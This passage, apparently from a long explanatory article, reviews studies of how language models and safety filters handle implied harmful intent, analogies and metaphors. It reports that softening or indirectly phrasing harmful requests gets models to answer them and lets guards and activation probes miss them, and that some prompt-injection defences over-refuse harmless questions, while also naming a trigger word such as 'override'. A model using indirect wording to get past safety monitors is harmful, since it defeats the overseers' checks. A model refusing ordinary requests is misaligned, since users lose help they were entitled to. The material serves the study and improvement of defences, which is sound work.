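while asking earns 10 − 5 = 5, assuming that the answer leads to a correct structure. Guessing is therefore better only if p is above 75%. With Pia p is 100%, so the model should never ask. With Lisa it is 33%, so guessing loses 3.3 points on average and the model should always ask about incomplete instructions.

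| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this strategy. GPT-5.1 had shown the clearest loss of confidence in Lisa, but it asked her no questions. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every incomplete instruction, whether or not it needed to. In a related experiment, the people who asked any questions did so on 37% of trials with Lisa and 28% with Pia, even though nobody answered them.

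This suggests that a model will usually act on the most likely reading of a request with an unstated aim, and that its doubts about the user may not change what it does. The experiment only involved honest mistakes about blocks, though, and a user with something to hide would give the model other clues.

### Where relations appear inside a model

Researchers can also look for relations in a model's activations. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the activations for every token. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied what happens in these layers when three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, complete analogies like "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to".

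The researchers first removed analogies that a model could get right or wrong for reasons unrelated to the analogy. The model had to be able to name the author of each book, but not to answer "George Orwell" without the part about Jane Austen. They then blocked the last token from drawing on particular earlier words. Blocking "*Persuasion*" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer. By those layers, the activations for "Jane Austen" seem to contain the information the model needs from the first pair.

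To find out what the model's activations contained, Lee and colleagues copied them into a different prompt that led the model to describe them in words. When the model got the analogy wrong, the activations usually still contained facts about the author, but they contained the relation "author of" much less often than when it got the analogy right.

A model can lose the relation in an analogy or fail to apply it. Lee and colleagues took analogies that a model had got wrong and replaced the first pair with one that had worked elsewhere, which corrected 32% to 38% of the answers. For the rest, they tried patching, which means copying activations from one place to another to see whether the output changes. Copying the activations for the second item, such as "Jane Austen", into the position of the word "as" corrected 26% to 38% of the remaining errors. In those cases, the information was present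 but hadn't reached the place where the model needed it. These figures are for the best combination of layers, chosen afterwards, so they are closer to an upper limit than a typical result. According to earlier research that Lee and colleagues cite, people can usually apply a relation once they have found it.

Lee and colleagues also looked for something like structural alignment in stories. At each layer of the model, they paired tokens from two stories if each was the other's closest match. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the model chose the right story, that story had more of these matches with the original than the wrong one did. When it chose wrongly, the wrong story had more in most layers. This fits structure-mapping theory, but it is only a correlation, and pairing similar tokens doesn't show that they play the same roles.

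Using activations from the middle layers, a small classifier could also tell analogous pairs of stories from misleading ones with about 83% accuracy. However, the misleading stories shared many nouns with the original and the analogous ones shared few, so the classifier could have succeeded by detecting repeated words. An activation probe for harmful requests could also rely on repeated words.

### Recognising a metaphor without interpreting it

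Li, Andersen and Lewis found in *The Geometry of Metaphor* (October 2026) that several open models have a fairly simple representation of whether a sentence is metaphorical. They compared sentences that differ in one word, such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry". Patching activations from one sentence into the other had a strong effect at the full stop, where the models seem to encode whether the sentence was literal.

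They then averaged the activations for many metaphorical sentences and for many literal ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction along which the model's activations change as text becomes more figurative. Adding a multiple of it to the activations h pushes the model towards a metaphorical reading:

new h = h + α(average for metaphorical − average for literal)

The number α sets the strength of the push. When a model had labelled a sentence wrongly, a push in the right direction corrected the label in 54% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Pushes also changed what models wrote. When asked what "icy" meant in "The pavement was icy", Llama 3.1 normally answered that it was extremely cold and slippery. After a stronger push, it answered "extremely cold and unfriendly". Across the seven models, pushes of this strength turned 26% to 52% of literal explanations into metaphorical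 ones, but only 3% to 28% of metaphorical ones into literal ones.

The direction seems to be fairly general. Li and colleagues used a related method, training on adjectives from eight areas, such as temperature, taste and texture. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, this general version worked better in every area than a version trained on that area alone. More training data explains some of this advantage, but in a control on another model that used equal amounts of data, the general version was still at least as good in six of the eight areas.

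The same study tested whether models could both identify and interpret metaphors. In one task the model labelled sentences like "The politician is glass" as metaphorical or literal. In the other it judged whether "The politician is transparent" was a good paraphrase. Seven of the eight models that took both tests did better at labelling. Llama 3.1 8B got 84% of the labels and 73% of the paraphrases right, when guessing would give 50% on either. Mistral 7B was the exception, with 65% on labels and 77% on paraphrases. The tasks may not be equally hard, so the gap isn't a precise measure, but it agrees with what Hu and colleagues found when Qwen inspected their notes.

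Another, more basic reason to keep the two abilities apart is that texts can be equally figurative and mean different things. "A warm welcome" and "an icy welcome" have opposite meanings, but both are metaphors, so both lie towards the same end of this direction. A probe that measured only how figurative a text was might respond to "A gardener prunes a rose so that it flowers more. Do that for my essay", but it would respond in the same way if the gardener fed the rose, which would call for a different edit. The probe might also miss a metaphor that runs over several sentences, because Li and colleagues tested only short English sentences with a single metaphorical word.

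Hu and colleagues also found a more specific signal in Qwen's activations, one that depends on what a metaphor implies for the task. They took short descriptions of slow procedures, such as checking every case again, and measured how far a note moved the activations towards those descriptions. Metaphorical notes moved the activations about three times as far as harmless notes on similar background subjects. In the best layer, a score based on this movement ranked a metaphorical note above a harmless one about 95% of the time. A filter would need this kind of information, but to measure it, the researchers had to decide in advance which procedures to look for.

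## What happens when a harmful goal is implied instead of stated

A model that can infer an unstated harmful goal may still fail to refuse the request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* found this for requests split into fragments across a long text. Filters would make up for this only if they caught the requests that the model fails to refuse.

### One request at three levels of explicitness

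Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested a model and seven filters on the same 647 harmful requests from three public test sets. Each request had three versions: an indirect one that implied the aim, a direct one that stated it plainly, and a blunt one that left nothing softened. A harmless set of the same kind might be:

- Blunt: "I want to remove the red wine from this tablecloth. Tell me how."
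- Direct: "How do I get red wine out of a tablecloth?"
- Indirect: "There's red wine on the tablecloth, and my mother wants it back on Sunday."

A good answer to any one of these requests would satisfy all three, and Karne's versions had to meet the same condition. Each original request was kept unchanged as the version for its own level, and a language model wrote the other two. Only 14 of the originals were indirect, so the model wrote nearly all the indirect versions. Two language models, including the one that did the rewriting, then checked that the versions had the same aim and that the levels were clearly distinct.

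Two people checked a sample of 100 sets. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, and they picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They put the versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of the sets, compared with 17% by chance. So the contrast between the indirect versions and the others is fairly well supported, but the contrast between the direct and blunt versions is weak.

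The main model, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were blunt, 71 when direct and 340 when indirect. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered 27, 114 and 482, respectively.

These counts are generous to anyone trying to get an answer, because each request had eight attempts and one harmful answer was enough. If every indirect request had the same 9% chance of success per attempt, the share answered at least once in eight attempts would be

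1 − (1 − 0.09)⁸ = 53%

which is what the study found for Gemma. The real chances surely differ between requests, so the result doesn't say how often a single attempt succeeds. It does show a large effect of wording, since the blunt versions had eight attempts too.

Karne tested whether the indirect requests were simply milder, which would have made the model right to answer them. Gemma had refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered a softer version, and Karne had those answers graded against the original request. Two automatic graders both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the requests (86%). Two people who each read 200 of the answers rated nearly all of them harmful. The model was therefore giving much the same help it had refused when asked bluntly.

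Not every change of wording has this effect. Kim (2026), in *Same Intent, Different Actions*, put 52 pairs of harmful and harmless requests into six Korean forms that differed in cues such as politeness and authority. When three Qwen3 models could only write text, they gave no unsafe responses to any of the forms. When they also had tools for taking actions, their rate of safety violations varied with the form and was highest for urgent requests. The aim can be as explicit in a polite request as in a rude one, so these results don't contradict Karne's. They suggest that hiding the aim matters more than tone, at least for models that can only write text.

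### What the filters caught

The seven filters were four guards, two activation probes and Latent Guard, which also uses the model's activations. Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations h with the average for 100 harmful prompts and the average for 100 harmless ones:

score = similarity(h, harmful average) − similarity(h, harmless average)

Karne set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary messages to ChatGPT, and used the same threshold at all three levels. The last column of the table shows how many of the 344 requests had a version that went unflagged and that the model answered.

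| | Flagged when indirect | Flagged when direct | Flagged when blunt | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 261 |

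As the wording became less explicit, every filter flagged fewer requests and the model answered more of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict, varied least with wording. It was also the least stable between runs, with 17% to 25% of its verdicts changing from one run to the next, because its scores cluster tightly at the top of the scale. The figures given here for it are majority votes over three runs.

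The filters flagged a smaller share of the indirect requests that Gemma answered than of those it refused. The answered requests matter more, because a filter adds little by flagging a request that the model would refuse anyway. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered and 26% of those it refused. The attention probe flagged 22% and 71%, respectively. The difference was small for gpt-oss-safeguard, at 55% and 63%.

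The requests that Gemma answered may have been less serious than the ones it refused, in which case the guards and the model were both responding to severity. To check, Karne split the requests into eight categories of harm. With the four guards combined, recall was higher on refused requests than on answered ones in every category, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.9. Severity can still vary within a category, so this doesn't rule out that explanation. The drop from blunt to indirect wording is better evidence because it compares versions of the same request.

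The probe that averaged its scores over all the words of the request, as in the formula near the start, caught only 7% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. The standard linear probe, which looks only at the last token, caught 21%. The indirect requests were the longest, with a median of 46 tokens, compared with 20 for the direct ones and 32 for the blunt ones. Averaging might therefore have diluted the scores of a few revealing words with those of many harmless ones, though the two probes also used different layers of the model.

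### Lower thresholds and stacked filters

Some of these misses come from the strict threshold. WildGuard ranked a random indirect request above a random ordinary message 96% of the time. With a threshold loose enough to flag 10% of ordinary messages, it missed 39 of the 344 indirect requests instead of 177, though Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. But flagging 10% of ordinary messages would be a high rate for a filter that blocks answers.

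The results also depend on which ordinary messages are used to set the thresholds. When Karne reset them to flag 1% of messages from a different chatbot site, WildGuard missed 258 of the 344 requests and Qwen3Guard missed 330. An operator therefore can't assume that a published recall figure will hold for its own users.

Combining filters helped little. When either WildGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard could flag a request, the pair missed 108, compared with 153 for the better filter alone. But the pair also raised more false alarms, flagging 1.8% of ordinary messages. At the same false-alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so most of the improvement came from accepting more false alarms.

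Each filter in a pair needs a stricter threshold to keep the total at 1%. Under that rule, none of the 21 possible pairs did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, and all seven filters together missed 184. Averaging the two filters' scores instead worked better for one pair, which missed 133.

A second filter is most useful if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Suppose two filters each miss 60% of these requests. Both would miss the same request 36% of the time if their misses were independent, and 60% of the time if they always missed the same requests. In the experiment, 15 of the 21 pairs missed requests together more often than expected if their misses were independent. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard shared 163 misses, modestly more than the expected 149. The stricter thresholds seem to have hurt this pair's performance at least as much as the overlap did.

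*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) also reports harmful requests missed by both Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3. It used persuasively worded requests and three smaller models. Among the requests that each model answered, both monitors missed 366, 411 and 568 respectively. These are counts, not rates, but they make it less likely that the overlap is specific to Karne's rewrites.

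### Directness inside the model and the guard

The filters and the model may fail together because they rely on similar signals. Karne measured how far each request's activations lay along the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. This distance is expressed in standard deviations of the same measure across the 10,000 ordinary messages.

Requests that Gemma refused scored 3.1 on average when indirect and 4.9 when blunt. Those it answered scored between 1.2 and 1.5 at every level of directness. Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1, between the two groups, so it would miss most of the requests Gemma answered. For the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer versions, the score fell by 3.8 between the blunt version and the one it answered. By this measure, the model detected less harm in the same request when the wording was softer.

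A similar measure inside Qwen3Guard also fell by 2.1 for these requests. This is only a correlation, so Karne tried changing the guard's activations directly, without changing the text. The method resembles the one Li and colleagues used to push a model towards metaphorical readings:

new h = h + α · s · e

Here e is the direction from the average indirect version to the average blunt one, and s is the average distance between a request's two versions, so at α = 1 the push is as large as the average change. Karne calculated the direction from half of the requests, then applied it to the indirect requests Gemma had answered in the other half.

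| Direction of the push | No push | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| From indirect to blunt | 26% flagged | 91% | 100% |
| The same, with the harm direction removed | 26% | 57% | 85% |
| From indirect to blunt, learned from harmless requests | 26% | 70% | 96% |
| Random | 26% | 28% | 26% |

The third row is the most informative because its direction came from 450 harmless requests, also written at three levels, and so contained no information about harm. Making requests look blunter in this way still got nearly all of them flagged, so Qwen3Guard seems to treat directness itself as a sign of danger.

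The experiment tested only one guard, and removing a single direction doesn't remove everything the guard represents about harm. The experiment also pushed only harmful requests. If the guard flagged harmless requests just as readily after a push, the method would be useless as a detector, although that result would further strengthen the case about directness.

In *Mood Matters* (2026), the model refused 100% of harmful requests phrased as commands and 98% of those phrased as statements. It also refused harmless requests most often in these two forms, at 25% and 30%, which suggests that its refusals depended on grammar as well as content.

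A model may also encode more information about a request than its refusals reflect. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3, a small open model. It copied progressively larger portions of the activations related to moral content from one request in each pair into the other. The model's moral judgements kept changing as the portions grew, but the effect on its refusals levelled off at that of a single direction related to harm. Refusal in this model thus seems to depend on a narrower signal than moral judgement does. Refusals in Llama 3.1 drew on broader moral content, so the breadth of the signal may depend on how developers train a model.

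If so, a model could work out what an indirect request is for, and even judge it wrong, without refusing. Neither study tested this directly, which would require asking the model what each indirect request was for and comparing its explanations with its refusals.

### Training a guard to ignore wording

If a guard relies too much on directness, training it on the same requests at several levels of explicitness might correct this. Karne used 450 of the 647 requests to train versions of Qwen3Guard and kept 197 for testing. Gemma had answered 105 of the test requests when they were phrased indirectly.

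After training, each version's threshold was reset so that it flagged 1% of ordinary messages. The table shows each version's recall on the 105 requests, its false positive rate on two kinds of harmless text, and its average recall on 24 other sets of harmful requests. The harmless prompts with alarming words are from XSTest, which includes the question about killing a Python process.

| Training examples | Recall on the 105 | Harmless indirect text flagged | Harmless text with alarming words flagged | Recall on other sets |
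|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful originals, ordinary harmless messages | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 4% | 0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests at three levels, ordinary harmless messages | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
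| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels, plus matched negatives and a penalty for change | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on harmful rewrites alone produced the highest recall, but the guard flagged 16% of harmless indirect text. All the rewritten indirect requests in its training data were harmful, so it had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm.

Adding harmless requests at the same three levels mostly fixed this. The false positive rate on indirect text fell from 16% to 1.1%, though recall also fell, from 98% to 89%. Suppose an operator receives a million indirect requests, 100 of which are harmful and would otherwise be answered. The first guard would catch about 98 of the 100 and raise 161,000 false alarms, while the second would catch 89 and raise 11,000. Most operators would presumably prefer the second.

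Both guards were still too sensitive to alarming words. They flagged 11% and 9% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 0.4% for the original guard. A guard trained on the harmful originals without any rewrites flagged 14%. The training data for all three new guards contained many harmful requests with words like "kill" and hardly any harmless ones.

The usual remedy for false alarms is to add hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from a public test of over-refusal. They barely reduced the false alarms on XSTest, and the guard trained on the original requests went from catching 42% of the 105 indirect requests to catching 4%.

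This seems to happen because these hard negatives tend to approach a sensitive subject indirectly, as persuasive harmful requests do, and are all labeled "safe". A guard trained on them can learn to treat this style as safe, whatever the request is for.

Training on harmful requests at three levels protected the guard from this on Karne's own test, where recall stayed at 91%, but not on other tests. On a separate group of persuasively worded requests, its recall fell from 36% to 4%, lower than the original guard's 8%. A guard that had learned to infer the aim of a request should have done well on both. The guard may therefore have reached 91% largely because it was familiar with how one model writes indirect requests, since the same model wrote the training and test versions.

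The last row of the table uses matched negatives, which are 450 safe requests that contain alarming words, each written at three levels. It also adds a penalty for moving away from the original guard's verdicts on harmless text:

loss = −log p(correct label) + w · Σ s(log s − log t)

The sum is over the guard's three possible verdicts. The new guard gives each verdict probability s, and the original gave it t. The second term is a penalty with weight w, and it is zero if the new guard agrees exactly with the original. It applies only to harmless examples, so it doesn't penalize changes in the guard's verdicts on harmful ones.

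Matched negatives alone reduced the false alarm rate on XSTest from 9.4% to 6.8%, and the penalty reduced it further to 4.8%, but recall on persuasively worded requests fell from 36% to 23%. The guard still flagged XSTest prompts about twelve times as often as the original did. More than tripling the number of matched negatives did not improve the results further.

Matched negatives also didn't work as a substitute for ordinary harmless text. When they were the only harmless examples, the guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary messages a score near the maximum. Its threshold then had to be set so high that it caught only 40% of the 105 indirect requests.

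The same training had similar effects on Llama Guard 3. After training on harmful and harmless requests at three levels, its recall rose from 5% to 91%, and it flagged 1.3% of harmless indirect text. But it also flagged 30% of the XSTest prompts, or 13% when trained with matched negatives and the penalty. Training can therefore make a guard much less dependent on directness, but so far it has also caused new false alarms. These results don't show whether other kinds of training can teach a classifier to infer intent.

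### Ordinary tasks with a harmful purpose

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* used five tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as turning on a stove or putting a bottle on a cabinet. Each instruction gave a reason and then the task, which was the same whether or not the reason was harmful. The reason could be harmless, imply harm to a person or animal, state the harm as a fact, or state it as the speaker's intention.

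The study's main robot model, π0.5, seemed to ignore the reason given for a task. It completed the task in 97% of runs with a harmless reason and in 95% to 97% with a harmful one. A second model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 19 of 20 runs when given the task alone but failed in all 560 runs that included a reason. It failed whether the reason was harmless or harmful because it couldn't handle the extra sentence, so these failures don't show that it is safe.

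The table shows how often people and filters flagged the instructions. Each level had 51 instructions, and the two annotators judged a sample of 50.

| | Harmless reason | Harm implied | Harm stated as a fact | Harm announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 10% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 6% | 33% | 92% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 2% | 94% |
| WildGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
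| Probe on π0.5 | 2% | 12% | 16% | 16% |
| Word-count classifier | 0% | 57% | 76% | 96% |

Most people recognized the harmful intent even when an instruction only implied it, while the best guard flagged 6% of those instructions. However, the people were looking for harm and also saw it in 10% of the harmless instructions, whereas the guards' thresholds were meant to flag only 1% of ordinary chat messages.

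A fairer comparison would allow the guards as many false alarms as the human annotators. The study came close to this by resetting the guards' thresholds on 71 harmless robot instructions. When WildGuard was allowed to flag about 10% of those, only 13% of the runs with implied harm ended with the task done and no flag raised, which is about as good as the annotators. Llama Guard 3 did much worse, at 62%, and Qwen3Guard reached 33% only by also flagging 13 of the 51 instructions with a harmless reason. At false positive rates of 1% to 3%, between 50% and 90% of the runs with implied harm were completed without a flag, depending on the guard. So at least one guard could detect implied harm, but only with more false alarms than most operators would accept.

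The last row of the table comes from a classifier that only counted words. It caught 57% of the instructions that implied harm, far more than any guard at the original thresholds, and flagged none of the harmless ones. The classifier had an advantage because it had trained on the study's own instructions and the guards hadn't. Still, its results show that the harmful and harmless versions differed in vocabulary, perhaps because pets and children appeared mainly in the harmful ones. A filter could therefore do well on this test without inferring the consequences of following an instruction.

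Probes on the language and vision models from which the robots were built separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. After robot training, the probes did worse, especially when the harm was only implied. Word counts can't explain the drop because the text was the same before and after, so the training must have changed how the models represented it. The models may still contain the information about harm in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

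The sample was small, with 51 instructions per level, all about the same simulated kitchen. A guard that flagged none of the 51 could still have a true flagging rate of up to 7%. Karne is also the first author of this study, which used the same three levels and much the same guards, so it extends the earlier result to robots without independently confirming it.

### Explicitness and relational structure

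None of these results is about analogies. The indirect tablecloth request above is a hint, which relies on what a listener knows about mothers and tablecloths. The Merlot question instead relies on a relation carried over from another case. Karne's study varied how openly a request stated its aim, but not who would do what to whom.

A purely relational detector would give the same verdict on all three versions of a request. In Karne's results, none of the seven filters did, so they all depend on wording to some extent, though possibly for different reasons. One filter might search for alarming words and find fewer of them in an indirect request. Another might infer the likely aim but still pass the request because its confidence is too low. These two filters would produce similar figures here but need different remedies.

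Filters would probably also miss many analogies, since an analogy can leave out the same words a hint does. But a lexical detector can still catch an analogy that names its target. An analogy may also be harder for the model to understand, in which case the filter would miss more requests but the model would give fewer useful answers. Karne's 28-fold increase in answered requests therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of analogies.

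The tablecloth trick described earlier points to a better test, which changes the relations but keeps the words the same. There seems to be no published test of this kind for harmful written requests, although several studies come close.

Outside safety research, *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) includes pairs such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", which use the same words but swap the roles. A classifier that only counts words can't tell these sentences apart. A safety test could use similar pairs in which only one word order describes something harmful.

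*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) changes one word in everyday questions about a picture. Some changes affect how two objects are related, as when "Can I put the pillow beside the crib?" becomes unsafe because "beside" is changed to "in". Others replace an object, such as boots with sandals for mowing a lawn. The people asking these questions don't have harmful goals, but the same design could work for requests with harmful goals.

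*Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) describes tests in which an ordinary request becomes unsafe because of the picture shown with it, so neither can be judged alone. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses 167 such pairs and replaces the picture, the request or both with harmless ones. This gives four combinations, of which only the original pair is harmful.

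Some arithmetic shows why all four are useful. Let τ be the effect of the original picture on a model's activations, ρ the effect of the original request, and ξ the extra effect of having both. Measured from the combination in which both are replaced, the four values are:

- Both original: τ + ρ + ξ
- Original picture only: τ
- Original request only: ρ
- Neither: 0

Subtracting the average of the three harmless combinations from the harmful one leaves ξ plus two thirds of both τ and ρ, so a detector built on that difference might still respond partly to the picture or the request alone. Subtracting the second and third values from the first and adding the fourth leaves only ξ. The same calculation would work for a written request whose two halves are harmful only together.

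*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) varied the topic, the requested operation and the level of detail independently across 147 harmful behaviours to test how each affected whether a model accepted a request. Making the operation neutral changed the acceptance rate by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. Six models also accepted at least 99.7% of requests that kept a link to a page on a harmful topic but asked for something protective or educational.

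These models evidently reacted more to what the user wanted to do with the topic than to the topic itself, which is closer to relational detection. But changing the operation also changed the wording, and sometimes made the request less natural. The study therefore doesn't attribute the 19 points to meaning alone, and recommends using human-written pairs to separate the effects of meaning and wording.

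Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, ran a related test on probes. They gave a model the same content twice, once with a policy clause that the content violated and once with a clause that it didn't. To pass, a probe had to detect whether the content violated the accompanying clause, since the content was equally harmful in both cases.

The policy clauses were much harder to learn than the difference between harmful and harmless requests. A probe on a model with 7 billion parameters needed about 920 labelled examples to rank harmful requests above harmless ones 90% of the time. It needed about 220,000 to do as well on the policy clauses. With a model ten times larger, the numbers fell to 120 and 88,000. No probe reached 95% on the clauses, even with a million examples.

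Some of this difficulty may come from the labels, which were probably less consistent for the clauses than for the other tasks. A successful probe wouldn't prove much about relations either, because it could learn to associate credit card numbers with a privacy clause without representing who would do what to whom.

Wu and Wei's harmful and harmless requests also show how hard it is to keep individual words from revealing which ones are harmful. A language model wrote the requests in pairs that were supposed to share as many words as possible, and a program tracked which words kept appearing in only one request of a pair. Even so, pairs with "never" in only the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it in only the harmless one by 13,896. Further editing reduced the difference to 7,377, out of more than half a million pairs. Swapping the roles, as with the cat and the mouse, would avoid the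 problem because both versions contain the same words.

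## What safety detectors respond to

The filters in Karne's experiment flagged fewer requests as the wording softened, even though the aim stayed the same. One likely cause is shortcut learning. If a cue appears under only one label in a classifier's training examples, the classifier can learn to detect that cue instead of what the labels were meant to record.

Suppose an operator trains a filter to enforce the imaginary ban on stain-removal advice, using 500 forbidden requests that all contain the word "remove" and 500 permitted ones that don't. A filter that looks for "remove" gets all 1,000 right, as does one that identifies what the user wants, but the word is easier to learn. The word filter fails only on new requests, where it flags "How do I remove a file from my desktop?" and misses the Merlot question. If the operator had included 50 more permitted requests that contained "remove",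 the word filter would have scored about 95%, and training would have favoured a more accurate rule.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, write the condition for a shortcut as

I(cue; label) ≫ I(intent; label)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the stain example the two sides are equal, so a cue may not even need to be more informative than intent. It may be enough to be simpler.

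### Keywords in guards

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for such cues in the training data of the guard WildGuard. They scored each word w against each label y (safe or harmful):

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y))

The first factor is how often the word and the label occur together, and the second measures how much the word raises the chance of the label. If half of all prompts are safe, and "how" appears in 20% of prompts, 90% of which are safe, its score for "safe" is 0.18 × log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.11. A word that appears in one prompt in a thousand, always a safe one, scores only 0.0007. The measure therefore favors words that are both common and strongly associated with one label, which are the ones a classifier gains most from learning.

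The five strongest signs of safety were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Signs of harm included "write", "create" and "generate". None of these is related to harm, but safe prompts in the training data tend to be questions and harmful ones tend to be commands. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this pattern to the use of a language model to write many of the examples.

They then gave two guards, WildGuard and NemoGuard, meaningless strings of 1 to 100 words drawn from the harmful side. The guards generally flagged these strings more often than strings of random words, and flagged more of them as they got longer. Words from the safe side made the guards less likely to flag harmful prompts. With these words present, NemoGuard passed up to 135 of 683 harmful prompts, and WildGuard up to 20.

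The table compares WildGuard's training data with six test sets. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really were harmful.

| | "Safe" words in the safe prompts | "Harmful" words in the safe prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | | |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| WildGuard's own test set | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% | 85.1% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 99.2% |
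| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% | 91.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% | 99.0% |

Precision is highest on test sets whose safe prompts use the vocabulary of the safe training prompts, and much lower on the others. But it doesn't fall steadily as the overlap shrinks, since WildGuard's precision is much higher on JailbreakBench, which has the fewest "safe" words, than on OR-Bench. Precision also depends on the share of harmful prompts in each set, so these figures aren't strictly comparable.

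In the same data, the harmful XSTest prompts contain even more "safe" words than the safe ones do (36.2%), yet WildGuard still caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts. A pure keyword detector couldn't produce this result, so keywords influence WildGuard's classifications but don't determine them.

Tasawong and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of keywords. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys who does what to whom, ran the guard on the shuffled version, and subtracted a fraction of that score from the original. At full strength, correcting for "harmful" words raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but cut recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for "safe" words raised recall to 95.0% but cut precision to 65.1%. Removing a keyword shortcut also removes the correct answers it produced, because the guard has no better method to replace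 it.

### Position and trigger words

Li and colleagues studied defences against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page it has to summarise. Two of these defences, StruQ and SecAlign, fine-tune the model to reject planted instructions. To find out what the models had learned, the team gave them prompts that each contained two harmless exam questions. The table shows the share of questions they refused from MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

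| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Attacks in the training data usually come late in the prompt, and the defended models seem to have learned to treat text near the end as hostile. When Li and colleagues put five questions in one prompt, a Mistral model with StruQ refused more often with each successive question.

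Part of this may be close to what the designers wanted, since StruQ teaches a model to follow instructions in one field of the prompt and ignore them in another, and a second, unrelated task looks like something an attacker might add. But the rates are too high for a defence that is not supposed to affect ordinary users. A series such as the one about chalk, mud and red wine also puts its real request last, so a detector with this bias could flag it for a reason unrelated to the request's aim.

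The evidence on trigger words is more mixed than the summary of the study suggests. It reports that adding a single word typical of attacks, such as "override", raises false refusals by up to 50%. The largest jumps came from two guards, ProtectAI's and Lakera's. The fine-tuned models refused at most 16% of the harmless prompts with trigger words, and one refused none. Li and colleagues also took the trigger words back out of the same 113 prompts:

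| | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Prompts with trigger words | The same prompts without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison because they use the same prompts. In those columns, the words account for 30 points of ProtectAI's rate but only 11 of Lakera's. Lakera's rate had risen by 49 points over ordinary prompts, so something else about these prompts was setting off Lakera's guard. FMOPS and Deepset flag most harmless prompts whatever words they contain, which makes them poor choices for studying triggers.

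A third claim, that the defences fail on unfamiliar topics, rests on lower exam scores after fine-tuning. Without a matching set of familiar topics, it's impossible to tell whether the topics or general damage to the model lowered the scores.

### Refusals as a sign of safety

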